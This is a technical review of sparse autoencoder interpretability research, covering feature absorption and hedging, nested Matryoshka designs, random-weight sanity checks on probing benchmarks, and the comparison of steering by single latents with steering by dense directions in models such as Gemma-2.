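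$$(1-\delta)\,s + (t + \delta s) = s + t$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, but the sum of the two latents falls from 2 to 1 as $\delta$ rises. Nothing changes on other S words, so the L1 penalty pushes $\delta$ towards 1.

The proof assumes that the decoder direction of the "short" latent can grow longer. Many SAEs fix the length of each decoder direction at 1, so the latent needs a value of √2 to write both parts. The penalty still falls, but only from 2 to about 1.41.

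The proof covers one family of weights and does not show that training will find them, so the researchers also trained small SAEs on artificial data. The data had four concepts, each represented by one of four perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions, and the SAE had four latents. One concept was present in 25% of examples and the others in 5% each. When the concepts occurred independently, each got its own latent. When one of the rarer concepts occurred only together with the common one, its latent added both directions to the reconstruction, and the latent for the common concept stopped firing on those examples. The other two concepts still had latents that tracked them perfectly.

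In this toy case, a k = 1 probe for the common concept has perfect precision but a recall of 0.8, because a fifth of the positive examples also contain the rarer concept. Adding a second latent brings recall to 1. A language model has many more words, so suppose that 100 of 1,000 S words each have their own absorbing latent. One latent then has a recall of 0.9, and each further latent adds only 0.001. Full recall takes 101 latents, but no added latent raises recall enough to count as a split. Absorption may be one reason many of the probe curves in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests rise slowly over hundreds of latents, but they did not test this.

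Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of the common concept varied, its latent still fired on the shared examples, but at 0.22 instead of 1. It fell to zero when the concept was somewhat weaker than usual. When the rarer concept occurred on its own 5% of the time, the value was 0.67. A value like 0.22 may be enough for a good AUC if the latent is zero on negative examples, but a cut-off of 0.5 would miss these examples.

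SAEs can absorb concepts without an L1 penalty. Absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK autoencoder, which instead fixes the average number of active latents across a batch of examples. With absorption, the SAE needs one fewer active latent to represent the concept, so it can use another to reconstruct something else.

### How often it happens

To measure absorption across whole SAEs, the researchers first found the latent or group of split latents for each letter. They then collected the words on which all of these latents were zero but the dense probe was correct. For each of these words, they estimated the effect of removing each active latent. A word counted as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect had a cosine similarity with the probe above 0.025 and an effect at least 1.0 larger than any other latent's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number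 the dense probe detects correctly.

The absorption rate was higher in wider SAEs and in SAEs with a lower L0, with no clear pattern by layer. Every SAE tested showed some absorption, including those trained for the study on small Qwen and Llama models. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of 49% for a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B with a width of about 65,000 and an L0 of 40. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports rates between 24% and 36% for other SAEs on four layers of the same model, with error ranges of about ±20 percentage points. The general trend is therefore better established than the rate for any one SAE.

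The original measure probably underestimates the absorption rate, because it doesn't count partial absorption or words for which several latents supply the letter together. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will give its answer, so changing the original token has little effect.

### Does a wider autoencoder help?

A narrow SAE has no latent to spare for "short", so it cannot absorb the S into one. A calculation by Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, helps to show why extra width encourages specific latents. They consider a family such as fruit, with $k$ of its members present at once, and charge the SAE a price $\lambda$ for each active latent. One latent per member costs $\lambda k$ and reconstructs everything. A single latent for fruit costs $\lambda$, plus an error of $\alpha^2 k$, where $\alpha$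 measures how much each member differs from the family. The general latent is cheaper only if

$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With one member present, no price is high enough. A token is only one word, so in the first-letter task the specific latent is always cheaper than the general one, provided the SAE has room for it. (Confusingly, they use "absorption" for the opposite outcome, in which the general latent replaces the specific ones.)

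But a narrow SAE may have no latent for a rarer concept. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some of the moved latents duplicated information the smaller SAE already had, so they made the reconstruction worse unless they replaced existing latents. Others improved the reconstruction, which means they supplied information the smaller SAE lacked. For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and the SAE with 768 had nothing similar. In all, 657 of the 1,536 latents had no close match in the smaller SAE.

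Many latents in the wide SAEs are also combinations of several features. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of 49,152 latents, giving it 2,304 latents with about four active at a time. It split the latent for Albert Einstein into parts that respond to scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. The capital-E part would be expected from absorption, in which the latent for a particular name also encodes its first letter.

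The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so these lists are incomplete. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model identified the original latent from five options 73% of the time, while random guessing would score 20%. The four wrong options were random latents, which makes this a fairly easy test.

An SAE can also learn latents for combinations of concepts when neither concept implies the other. Leask and colleagues imagine a model that stores three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger SAE can have nine, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with one. A probe for "blue" then needs three latents instead of one, even though the model has not changed.

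Extra width can therefore raise the score of the best single latent by adding a latent for a missing concept, or lower it by splitting an existing concept across several latents. Leask and colleagues probed their range of GPT-2 SAEs on eight datasets, using either one latent or 50. They describe the relationship between width and single-latent accuracy as complex and dependent on the dataset, and recommend trying several widths for each task. Results from other tests are also mixed. Gao and colleagues found that wider SAEs generally had better single latents, while Kantamneni and colleagues found that width hardly mattered.

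Even a very large SAE may leave out many concepts. In one simulation, Michaud and colleagues assumed that each latent added to a single curved concept kept reducing the SAE's loss. Under that assumption, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million concepts.

### Nested autoencoders

The best-known attempt to prevent absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann and colleagues trained one with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B and required it to reconstruct each activation five times, using the first 2,048 latents, then the first 6,144, and so on up to the full list. Leaving out a small term that keeps latents from going unused, the loss is

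$$\sum_{m} \Big\lVert h - b - \sum_{i \le m} z_i d_i \Big\rVert_2^2$$

where $m$ takes the five sizes in turn. If the latent for "short" comes late in the list, the early latents must reconstruct "short" without it. The S latent then has to fire on "short", or the early reconstructions will lack the letter. Nothing in this argument prevents absorption between two latents in the same group.

Bussmann and colleagues first tested Matryoshka SAEs on artificial data, where the latent for a general concept kept firing even when a more specific latent also fired. They then tested them on a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents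 for "Lily" and "Sue" and a latent for female names without these gaps.

On Gemma-2-2B, they compared SAEs with an L0 of 40:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

For first letters, the nested design brings the number of latents close to the ideal of one per concept. Bussmann and colleagues also ran k = 1 probes on 35 tasks covering professions, sentiment, languages, code and news, averaging latents over the whole text. Matryoshka SAEs beat BatchTopK SAEs at every L0 and had the best scores of all seven designs at low L0. As width grew from about 4,000 to 16,000 to 65,000, they improved or held steady on almost all measures, while the other designs often got worse.

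*SynthSAEBench* likewise finds that Matryoshka SAEs match known concepts best on artificial data despite poor reconstruction. At low L0 they lose some of this lead, mainly because many of their latents never fire. Bussmann and colleagues found no clear advantage for Matryoshka SAEs on models trained to play chess and Othello, and training with five nested levels took about 50% longer.

A less obvious drawback is that the early groups are in effect narrow SAEs. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that a narrow SAE mixes related concepts. They trained an SAE with a single latent on two perpendicular concepts. The second concept occurred in 20% of the cases where the first did, and never without it. The latent pointed mostly along the first concept but also partly along the second, with a cosine about a quarter as large. This mixing lowers the average reconstruction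 error because the latent reproduces a little of the second concept whenever that concept occurs. A stronger sparsity penalty does not prevent the mixing, because mixing does not make the latent fire more often.

They call this hedging. To measure it in real SAEs, they added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and checked whether the old decoder directions moved along the new ones by more than chance. On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much worse at widths of 4,096 and below, but still present at 65,536. The first group in Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka SAE has 2,048 latents, well within the range where hedging was worst.

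Absorption and hedging cause different errors in a k = 1 probe. Absorption lowers recall because the latent is zero on some positive examples. Hedging distorts the latent's values and may cause false positives when the second concept occurs without the first. Chanin and colleagues improved Matryoshka SAEs by changing the weight of each nested level in the loss, but this did not eliminate either problem.

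*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also points out that, even with nesting, different training runs or sparsity levels may produce different sets of latents. A latent that detects a concept well in one SAE may therefore have no counterpart in another.

Other proposed fixes keep a single level and change the incentives in training. *C2R* (2026) attributes splitting and absorption to the usual objective, which treats each example separately, and adds a penalty that encourages the SAE to choose the same latents for the same content across a batch. It reports less splitting and absorption without worse reconstruction. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) disrupts co-occurrence patterns in the training text and reports less absorption on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. This could weaken the incentive for absorption for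 many pairs of concepts, but changing the surrounding text cannot separate some pairs, since "short" begins with S wherever it appears.

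## Whether one-latent scores show that concepts were learned

The score of a k = 1 probe is the score of the best latent among all the candidates. The Italy latent ranked first among about 131,000, but some latent would have ranked first even if none had anything to do with countries. To interpret its score, we need to know how well the best latent would score in an SAE that had learned nothing.

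In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with some of their weights frozen at random values. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones, so the researchers consider current tests insufficient to show that an SAE has learned meaningful concepts. How far this applies to one-latent detection depends on which weights they froze.

### The best of many random directions

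In $d$ dimensions, a random direction has a cosine of at least $t$ with a fixed direction with a probability of at most $e^{-dt^2/2}$, a bound that Korznikov and colleagues also use. Among $N$ random directions, the best cosine is therefore close to the $t$ at which $N e^{-dt^2/2} = 1$, which is

$$t \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{d}}$$

Among 65,536 random latent directions in a space with 2,304 coordinates, the one closest to the concept's direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.1 with it. In the worked example on Italy, where the classes differ by 6σ along the concept's direction, the best random direction keeps about 0.59σ of that difference and has an AUC of about 0.66 without any learning.

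Adding latents increases the best cosine slowly, because it depends on the logarithm of their number. Squaring the number of latents, to about four billion, raises the best cosine only to 0.14. A cosine of 0.3 would take about $10^{45}$ random directions.

This alignment is accidental but real, unlike a lucky fit to the texts used for selection. Suppose we choose the best of 65,536 random directions using 200 labelled texts, half of them positive. By a rough estimate, the chosen direction has an AUC of 0.74 on those texts and 0.60 on fresh ones. With 4,000 labelled texts, the figures are 0.66 and 0.65. The accidental alignment remains on held-out texts, and more labels make it easier to find.

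Because the noise in real activations is unequal across directions, the formula may greatly understate the effect. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two class means and $T$ the noise variance summed over all coordinates. A random direction picks up an average share of the noise, so for the best of $N$ directions,

$$\frac{\text{difference between classes}}{\text{noise}} \approx \sqrt{2\ln N}\;\frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert}{\sqrt{T}}$$

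The number of dimensions cancels out, so the result depends on the concept's share of the total variance. In the worked example, with equally large classes, that share is only 0.4%. If it were 1%, the best random direction would have an AUC of about 0.75, and at 5% it would reach about 0.94. A dataset that contrasts two very different kinds of text could easily produce a share that large, so a high score on an easy task may be little evidence that the concept was learned.

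### Autoencoders with frozen weights

Korznikov and colleagues took activations from layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. Their SAEs had 32 times as many latents as the residual stream has coordinates, which is 73,728 for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. The main designs were BatchTopK and JumpReLU, which learns a separate firing threshold for each latent. Alongside each fully trained SAE, they trained three restricted versions on the same 500 million tokens:

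- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder directions stay random, so training can change only the thresholds and the decoder.
- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder directions stay random, but the encoder trains normally.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The encoder trains normally.

The table gives averages over three runs for the BatchTopK SAEs, with an L0 of 160. Probing scores are accuracies on SAEBench's original tasks, where guessing gives 0.5.

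| Test | Model and layer | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 probing | Gemma, 12 | 0.721 | 0.692 | 0.659 | 0.638 |
| k = 1 probing | Gemma, 19 | 0.806 | 0.730 | 0.758 | 0.722 |
| k = 1 probing | Llama, 16 | 0.766 | 0.689 | 0.752 | 0.713 |
| k = 5 probing | Gemma, 12 | 0.849 | 0.797 | 0.723 | 0.731 |
| k = 5 probing | Gemma, 19 | 0.900 | 0.818 | 0.823 | 0.812 |
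| k = 5 probing | Llama, 16 | 0.874 | 0.771 | 0.848 | 0.798 |
| Causal editing | Gemma, 12 | 0.720 | 0.554 | 0.728 | 0.641 |
| Causal editing | Gemma, 19 | 0.512 | 0.493 | 0.509 | 0.492 |
| Causal editing | Llama, 16 | 0.533 | 0.491 | 0.519 | 0.492 |

According to the abstract, the restricted versions "match" fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one, and no single version did this well on both tests.

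Detection depends only on the encoder, which trained normally in two of the three restricted versions. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* confirms this by shuffling the decoder directions of a public Gemma SAE among its latents, which changed the k = 5 probing scores by no more than 0.001. So a good probing score from an SAE with a frozen decoder doesn't show that random latents can detect concepts.

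The frozen encoder is the right control for detection, and its k = 1 accuracy was 0.05 to 0.12 below that of the fully trained SAE across both designs and all three layers. With random encoder directions drawn in either of two ways, the difference was statistically significant in 11 of 12 comparisons. Across all the restricted versions, it was significant in 21 of 30. The other nine are weak evidence of equality because there were only three runs of each SAE.

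Still, the frozen encoder's scores are uncomfortably high. With k = 1, it achieved between 60% and 80% of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing. Someone who saw only an average accuracy of 0.72 could not tell whether it came from a trained SAE at layer 12 or a random encoder at layer 19. Training mattered more with five latents, where the frozen encoder made 1.6 to 2.1 times as many errors as the trained SAE.

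Korznikov and colleagues also drew the random encoder directions to follow the spread of real activations. These directions detected concepts less well in five of six cases. Many of them probably pointed along the same few directions of large variation, which would leave the probe with fewer distinct candidates.

### How much freedom the soft-frozen decoder has

A latent can be useful without pointing exactly at a concept. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a soft-frozen decoder is almost certain to miss any given concept, because the probability that one of its directions could move all the way to the concept's direction is less than $10^{-315}$. But a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its random start can have a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any other direction, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. This is six times the best cosine reached by chance. In the worked example, an encoder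 direction with a cosine of 0.6 would have an AUC of 0.99.

They also tried stricter limits. When they required a cosine of at least 0.95 with the starting direction, the causal editing score at layer 12 of Gemma fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and k = 1 accuracy fell from 0.659 to 0.637. Even under this limit, a latent that starts orthogonal to a concept can reach a cosine of 0.31 with it. The results show that SAEs can work well when their directions stay close to where they started, but not that they work well with random directions.

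For causal editing, they used RAVEL, a test that resembles Chaudhary and Geiger's swaps between cities. The score is the average of how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score 0.5. The fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 at layer 19 of Gemma and in Llama, so we learn little from the restricted versions coming close. At layer 12, where editing worked, the frozen decoder scored 0.554, not much better than doing nothing.

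### Which benchmarks can tell good autoencoders from bad

A flaw in the benchmark could also explain why trained and random SAEs score so similarly. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* tested six measures of SAE quality, including SAEBench's original version of sparse probing, with five datasets, and a version that uses Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks.

The simplest test scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. At k = 1, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.009 on the original version and 0.001 on the 113-task version. If two SAEs are each scored once, the original version can reliably detect differences of at least 0.035, and the 113-task version can detect differences of at least 0.004. Korznikov and colleagues used the original version. The gap of 0.029 between their fully trained SAE and the frozen decoder at layer 12 would be too small to trust from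 single runs, although averaging over three runs helps.

Another test used artificial activations made from 16,384 known concepts. The researcher trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each and checked whether those with decoder directions closer to the true concepts also scored higher. The rank correlation between closeness and k = 1 probe score was 0.70 for concepts that the SAEs had room to represent, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0.01 for concepts too rare for them to represent, as expected. One-latent accuracy therefore reflects whether an SAE has found the right directions, at least when concepts behave like those in the simulation. At k = 16, almost every SAE scored above 0.99, although their average cosine with the true directions ranged only from 0.56 to 0.79, so probes with fewer latents can be more informative for comparing good SAEs.

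Finally, the study followed SAEs during training. Both probing versions distinguished between four very different SAEs, the 113-task version more clearly. The study then compared four variants of the Matryoshka design, training each from three random starting points. With the original k = 1 probe, a different variant scored best for each starting point. The 113-task version still detected a small real difference between the variants.

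The study calls the 113-task version the most reliable measure it tested and accepts the original version for general use. It rejects two measures that delete latents to change what a classifier predicts. One of them ranked a perfect artificial SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones, and scores on both could get worse as training continued. However, a reliable measure isn't necessarily sensitive to learning. In a reduced run of the tests at k = 5, the public Gemma SAE scored 0.86 and 0.88 on the two probing versions, while an SAE with random weights and the same L0 still scored about 0.74 on both. The study warns that a casual reader could mistake the random SAE for a weak but meaningful one.

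### A hundred times less training data

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) studied how much training data an SAE needs. They trained four SAE designs on three language models, using 5, 25, 50 or 500 million tokens, and ran SAEBench's tests on each SAE. They also matched the latents of each smaller run one to one with those of the 500-million-token run. A latent counted as recovered only if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same latent in the other run, each with a cosine similarity above 0.7. The table shows the results for two designs on Gemma-2-2B.

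| Training tokens | k = 1 accuracy relative to 500 million, ReLU | k = 1 accuracy relative to 500 million, BatchTopK | Latents recovered, ReLU | Latents recovered, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | −0.018 | +0.022 | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | −0.016 | +0.036 | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | −0.004 | +0.006 | 47% | 29% |

For ReLU, the losses at 5 and 25 million tokens are statistically significant but small. For BatchTopK, scores were slightly higher with less data, but not significantly. A BatchTopK autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens shares only one latent in fifty with the larger run, but is just as good at one-latent detection.

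SAEs may learn the common concepts in these tasks very early, or the test may barely respond to learning. The frozen encoders help to decide between these explanations. At layer 12 of Gemma, with about the same width and an L0 of 160, a BatchTopK autoencoder scored 0.638 with a random encoder, 0.747 after 5 million tokens and 0.721 after 500 million. The random score comes from Korznikov and colleagues, who trained on a different collection of text, but their fully trained SAE also scored 0.721. Most of the improvement over a random encoder therefore seems to come from the first 1% of the data, which suggests that the test does respond to learning, but only early in training.

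Yet a one-latent score is weak evidence of which latents an SAE has learned. In one poorly aligned pair from Ghosh and colleagues, the latent from the smaller run responds to the word "average" and its counterpart responds to mathematical formatting. Two of the three example pairs have the same index in both SAEs, which suggests that the runs shared a random starting point, so recovery rates might be even lower for fully independent runs.

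### Language models that never trained

Researchers can use frozen encoders to test whether the SAE's training matters, and can test whether the language model's training matters by training an ordinary SAE on a transformer with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran the second test in 2025, and Korznikov and colleagues cite it as showing that SAEs find apparent concepts even in a model with no learned structure.

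Even an untrained transformer gives each token its own vector, so activations on "Rome" differ from activations on "Paris". An SAE could learn a latent for "Rome", and a probe could use it to find texts about Italy. The latent would detect words in the input rather than a concept the model had learned. Comparing trained and untrained models would therefore be most useful for concepts with an obvious vocabulary, such as living rooms or basketball. For a concept such as whether a question can be answered, a trained model should have a much larger advantage.

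### What a high score still shows

A person who wants to flag texts about Italy can still use a latent with an AUC of 0.989, regardless of how its direction arose, provided that the score holds up on the texts they need to classify. A probe also shows at which layer information can be read and from how few numbers, even if training did not create the latent for that purpose.

Chance also probably doesn't explain the best individual results. By the variance formula, the best of 131,000 random directions would reach an AUC of 0.989 only if the difference between Italian and other texts accounted for about 10% of the variance in the activations. That seems like a lot for one country, though checking it would take only minutes. Averages over many tasks hide such strong results. If training produced excellent latents for a fifth of the concepts and did nothing for the others, the average gain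 over a random encoder might be only a few points.

Other measures separate trained SAEs from restricted ones more clearly. Korznikov and colleagues found significantly better reconstruction from the fully trained SAE in all 30 comparisons. Shuffling the decoder, which left probing results unchanged, lowered the RAVEL score of the public Gemma SAE from 0.70 to 0.29. But an SAE can reconstruct much of its input without finding the directions that make it up. Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. A BatchTopK autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the directions. The space was unusually crowded, since cross-talk from the 19 or so other active concepts would typically be 0.4 times as strong as a concept's own signal. Recovery was still possible, since a TopK autoencoder found 99.9%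 of the directions.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. They recommend training all three restricted versions alongside any new design, with several seeds, and looking at the gap on each measure separately.

### A better test of one latent

For a claim about one latent, the most important control to add is a random encoder with the same width and L0 as the trained SAE. The researcher should select its best latent using the same labelled texts and procedure, repeat this with several random encoders, and report the gap between trained and random scores for each concept as well as the average. An AUC of 0.95 is much stronger evidence of learning if random encoders reach 0.65 than if they reach 0.93. If training a complete control SAE takes too much compute, random directions with tuned thresholds need almost none and are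 enough for a detection test.

A separate check is to shuffle the labels before selecting a latent. The selected latent should then score about 0.5 on held-out texts, and a higher score would suggest a leak between the training and test sets. This check would not detect accidental alignment, because shuffling destroys the connection between the concept and the activations.

Both checks use the same dataset, so neither can show whether the latent relies on a shortcut such as text length. Detecting a shortcut requires testing the same latent, without reselecting it, on a second dataset with different negative examples. A dense probe on both datasets shows how much readable information the latent misses. Retraining the SAE from another random start shows whether a similar latent reappears. If it does not, the original latent may still be a useful detector, but it would be hard to argue that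 it is the model's own unit for the concept.

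## Steering with one latent, several latents or a dense direction

A latent could pass all of these detection tests and still do nothing useful when someone increases its value. This wouldn't necessarily mean the SAE is flawed, because a direction that is ideal for recognising a concept can be poor for producing it.

### Reading a concept and writing it

In a toy example, an activation has only two coordinates, A and B. Both contain the same noise $n$, which varies widely from text to text. Texts about Italy also add 1 to A.

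| Text | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| About Italy | $n + 1$ | $n$ |
| About something else | $n$ | $n$ |

A alone detects Italy weakly, and B alone doesn't detect it at all. The difference A − B is 1 for every text about Italy and 0 for every other text, so a probe along the direction (1, −1) is perfect. Steering along that direction would raise A, but it would also lower B, which is unrelated to Italy, and later layers might react to the change in B. The direction (1, 0), which is the difference between the average text about Italy and the average other text, is better for steering, although it detects Italy poorly.

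A latent can handle this case because it can detect the concept with an encoder direction of (1, −1) and steer with a decoder direction of (1, 0), while a dense probe has only one direction for both. In principle, this gives SAEs an advantage in steering. But SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations with few active latents, so their decoder directions may include more than the concept. For example, the decoder direction of the latent for "short" also includes part of the direction for words that begin with S.

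Even a perfect decoder direction only determines what goes into the later layers. For a small push, the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens change by approximately

$$\alpha\,J_c\,d$$

where $d$ is the decoder direction, $\alpha$ is the strength and $J_c$ is a matrix that describes how the later layers respond in context $c$. A probe never involves $J_c$. If $J_c d$ is close to zero, the later layers ignore the latent, however well it detects the concept. If $J_c$ differs between contexts, the same push can have different effects in different texts.

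### One latent turned up high

The best-known case of control through one latent is Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic briefly opened to the public in May 2024. Anthropic had fixed one latent, which fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, at a very high value. This made the model bring up the bridge in answers on unrelated subjects.

*Qwen-Scope* reports a milder effect from steering a Qwen3 model as it continued a story written in modern Chinese. When the researchers activated a latent associated with classical Chinese, the continuation shifted to a classical literary style but still followed the prompt.

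These cases show that one latent can be enough to control a topic or a style. They don't show how often this works, because the researchers picked latents that made good demonstrations. Golden Gate Claude also shows why control is harder to score than detection. Its output mentioned the bridge, but a user who had asked for a recipe might still have found the answer unhelpful.

### Five hundred concepts instead of one bridge

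*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well single latents steer in general by comparing them with other methods on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The tests covered two layers of each model and 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from Neuronpedia, a website with automatically written descriptions of SAE latents, so each concept had a matching latent in the Gemma Scope SAE for that layer.

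GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples for each concept by answering ordinary instructions and working the concept into its answers. The negative examples were the Gemma model's answers to instructions that didn't mention the concept. Each method that needed training had 144 examples, half of them positive. The test set also included hard negatives, which are texts that use a related word in a different sense. For a concept about bridges, a hard negative might be a text about the card game bridge.

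In the detection test, the researchers used each method to score how strongly texts expressed the concept, then calculated the AUC from those scores. In the steering test, the model answered 10 instructions for each concept while the researchers added the method's direction to the residual stream. They tried 14 strengths, used five of the instructions to choose the best for each concept, and reported results on the other five.

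A language model judged each answer on three scales from 0 to 2. The scales measured how well the answer included the concept ($C$), how well it related to the instruction ($I$) and how fluent it was ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{C}+\dfrac{1}{I}+\dfrac{1}{F}}$$

which is 0 if any of the three is 0. A fluent answer that mentions only the bridge and ignores the question scores 0, as does a good answer that never mentions the bridge. The table shows averages over the four layers.

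| Method | Detection, AUC | Steering, 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent with the best AUC on the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Dense probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting here means that a language model rated the texts in the detection test and, in the steering test, wrote an instruction to include the concept. The difference in means is the average activation on positive examples minus the average on negative ones.

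Each rating is a whole number, so any score above zero is at least 1. An average of 0.165 therefore means that at most about one answer in six scored above zero when the model was steered with a latent. With prompting, at least 45% did. Steering with a latent mostly failed to produce answers that both included the concept and made sense.

Choosing the latent that best detected the concept, instead of the one with the matching description, raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. The dense probe detected concepts almost as well as any method, yet it steered worse than either kind of latent. This may be the problem shown in the two-coordinate example, since logistic regression can put weight on directions that only cancel noise. The difference in means doesn't put weight on such directions, and it steered more than twice as well as the dense probe with nearly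 the same AUC.

The difference in means also steered slightly better than the latents. In the results table, it beat the matching latent in 58.7% of comparisons, counting ties as half a win, but the paper's text gives 61.6%. Since most answers in both groups scored zero, many of these comparisons were probably ties.

### What one trained direction can do

Like a latent, ReFT-r1 uses a single direction in the residual stream. Wu and colleagues designed it to learn detection and steering together. It computes a value for each token,

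$$z_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_t\cdot w)$$

and during training adds $w$ to the activations, scaled by the average of the highest values in the text. Training adjusts $w$ so that the model becomes more likely to write the positive examples, with a penalty on the remaining values. The same direction both reads and writes, but the outputs help to determine it.

With the ReFT-r1 direction at layer 10, Gemma-2-2B scored 0.633, close to the 0.698 it scored with prompting. One dimension is therefore often enough to steer a small model, although the right one is rarely among the SAE's latents. In the larger model, prompting scored above 1.07 at both layers, while ReFT-r1 scored 0.630 at layer 20 and 0.401 at layer 31. This may be because a larger model is better at following a written instruction to include a concept.

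Training a vector on outputs doesn't guarantee good steering either. A simpler method trained a vector to make the positive examples more likely, without also training it to detect the concept, and scored 0.026, the lowest of all the methods.

With all these methods, stronger steering always made answers less relevant to the instruction. At the earlier layers, the concept appeared more strongly as steering increased, up to a point, and then faded, while at the later layers it kept getting stronger. Single latents thus face the same trade-off as dense directions, but at any given level of relevance, ReFT-r1 put more of the concept into the answer.

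### How fair the test was to latents

The detection results depend partly on which model wrote the texts. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives, so a detector could score higher by recognising GPT-4o mini's vocabulary. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUC of 0.914, almost the same as the best latents. The hard negatives reduce this problem because GPT-4o mini wrote them too.

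The main concern with the steering result is whether the latents' descriptions were accurate. If a latent is labelled "bridges" but represents tall structures, a steered model that writes about towers gets no credit. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic descriptions often focus on individual words and miss more abstract patterns, and that this explains at least part of the poor result. The SAEs for Gemma-2-2B were also trained on the base model, while the test used the instruction-tuned version.

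The researchers chose the benchmark's second kind of latent by its AUC on labelled texts, without using descriptions, and it steered no better. Better descriptions would help someone who picks latents by their descriptions, but a more promising remedy is to choose latents by their effect on the model's output.

### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

In "SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features" (2025), Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov distinguish between input features, latents that mainly capture patterns in the model's input, and output features, latents that affect its output in ways people can understand. They select latents by an output score, which depends on how intervening on a latent changes the model's output.

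In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared this output score with a measure of their own. They trained 90 SAEs with about 16,000 latents each on Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B, took 100 latents from each SAE, and scored steering with AxBench's method.

Their own measure takes the $k$ most likely next tokens (again a different k from the one in k-sparse probes) and calculates

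$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k}\log p_j$$

before and after amplifying a latent. They keep the latents for which $C_k$ changes most in either direction. The measure requires only one extra run of the model per latent. It shows that a latent changes the prediction, but not whether the change has anything to do with the concept.

| Latents included | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
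|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in $C_k$ | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The output score raises the average by 70% to 80%, and the change in $C_k$ at least doubles it. The paper reports that its measure beats the output score by 52.5% on average, but the gains calculated from the table's averages are 41%, 37% and 13%. The 52.5% may be an average of the individual SAEs' percentage gains.

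The selected scores cover only the latents that pass the filter, and therefore only some of the concepts. Suppose 20 of 100 latents score 0.7 and the rest score 0, for an average of 0.14. A filter that keeps 40 latents, including those 20, raises the average to 0.35 without improving any latent. Someone who wants the model to write about Italy can use the filter to predict whether the Italy latent is likely to work. If it isn't, they still need another latent or another method.

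Wang and colleagues also divided the ranked latents into groups, tested each group's steering, and kept the best group for each SAE. This probably inflates the selected scores somewhat. They used groups of the same size for the output score, so the comparison between the two filters is fairer than the comparison with all latents.

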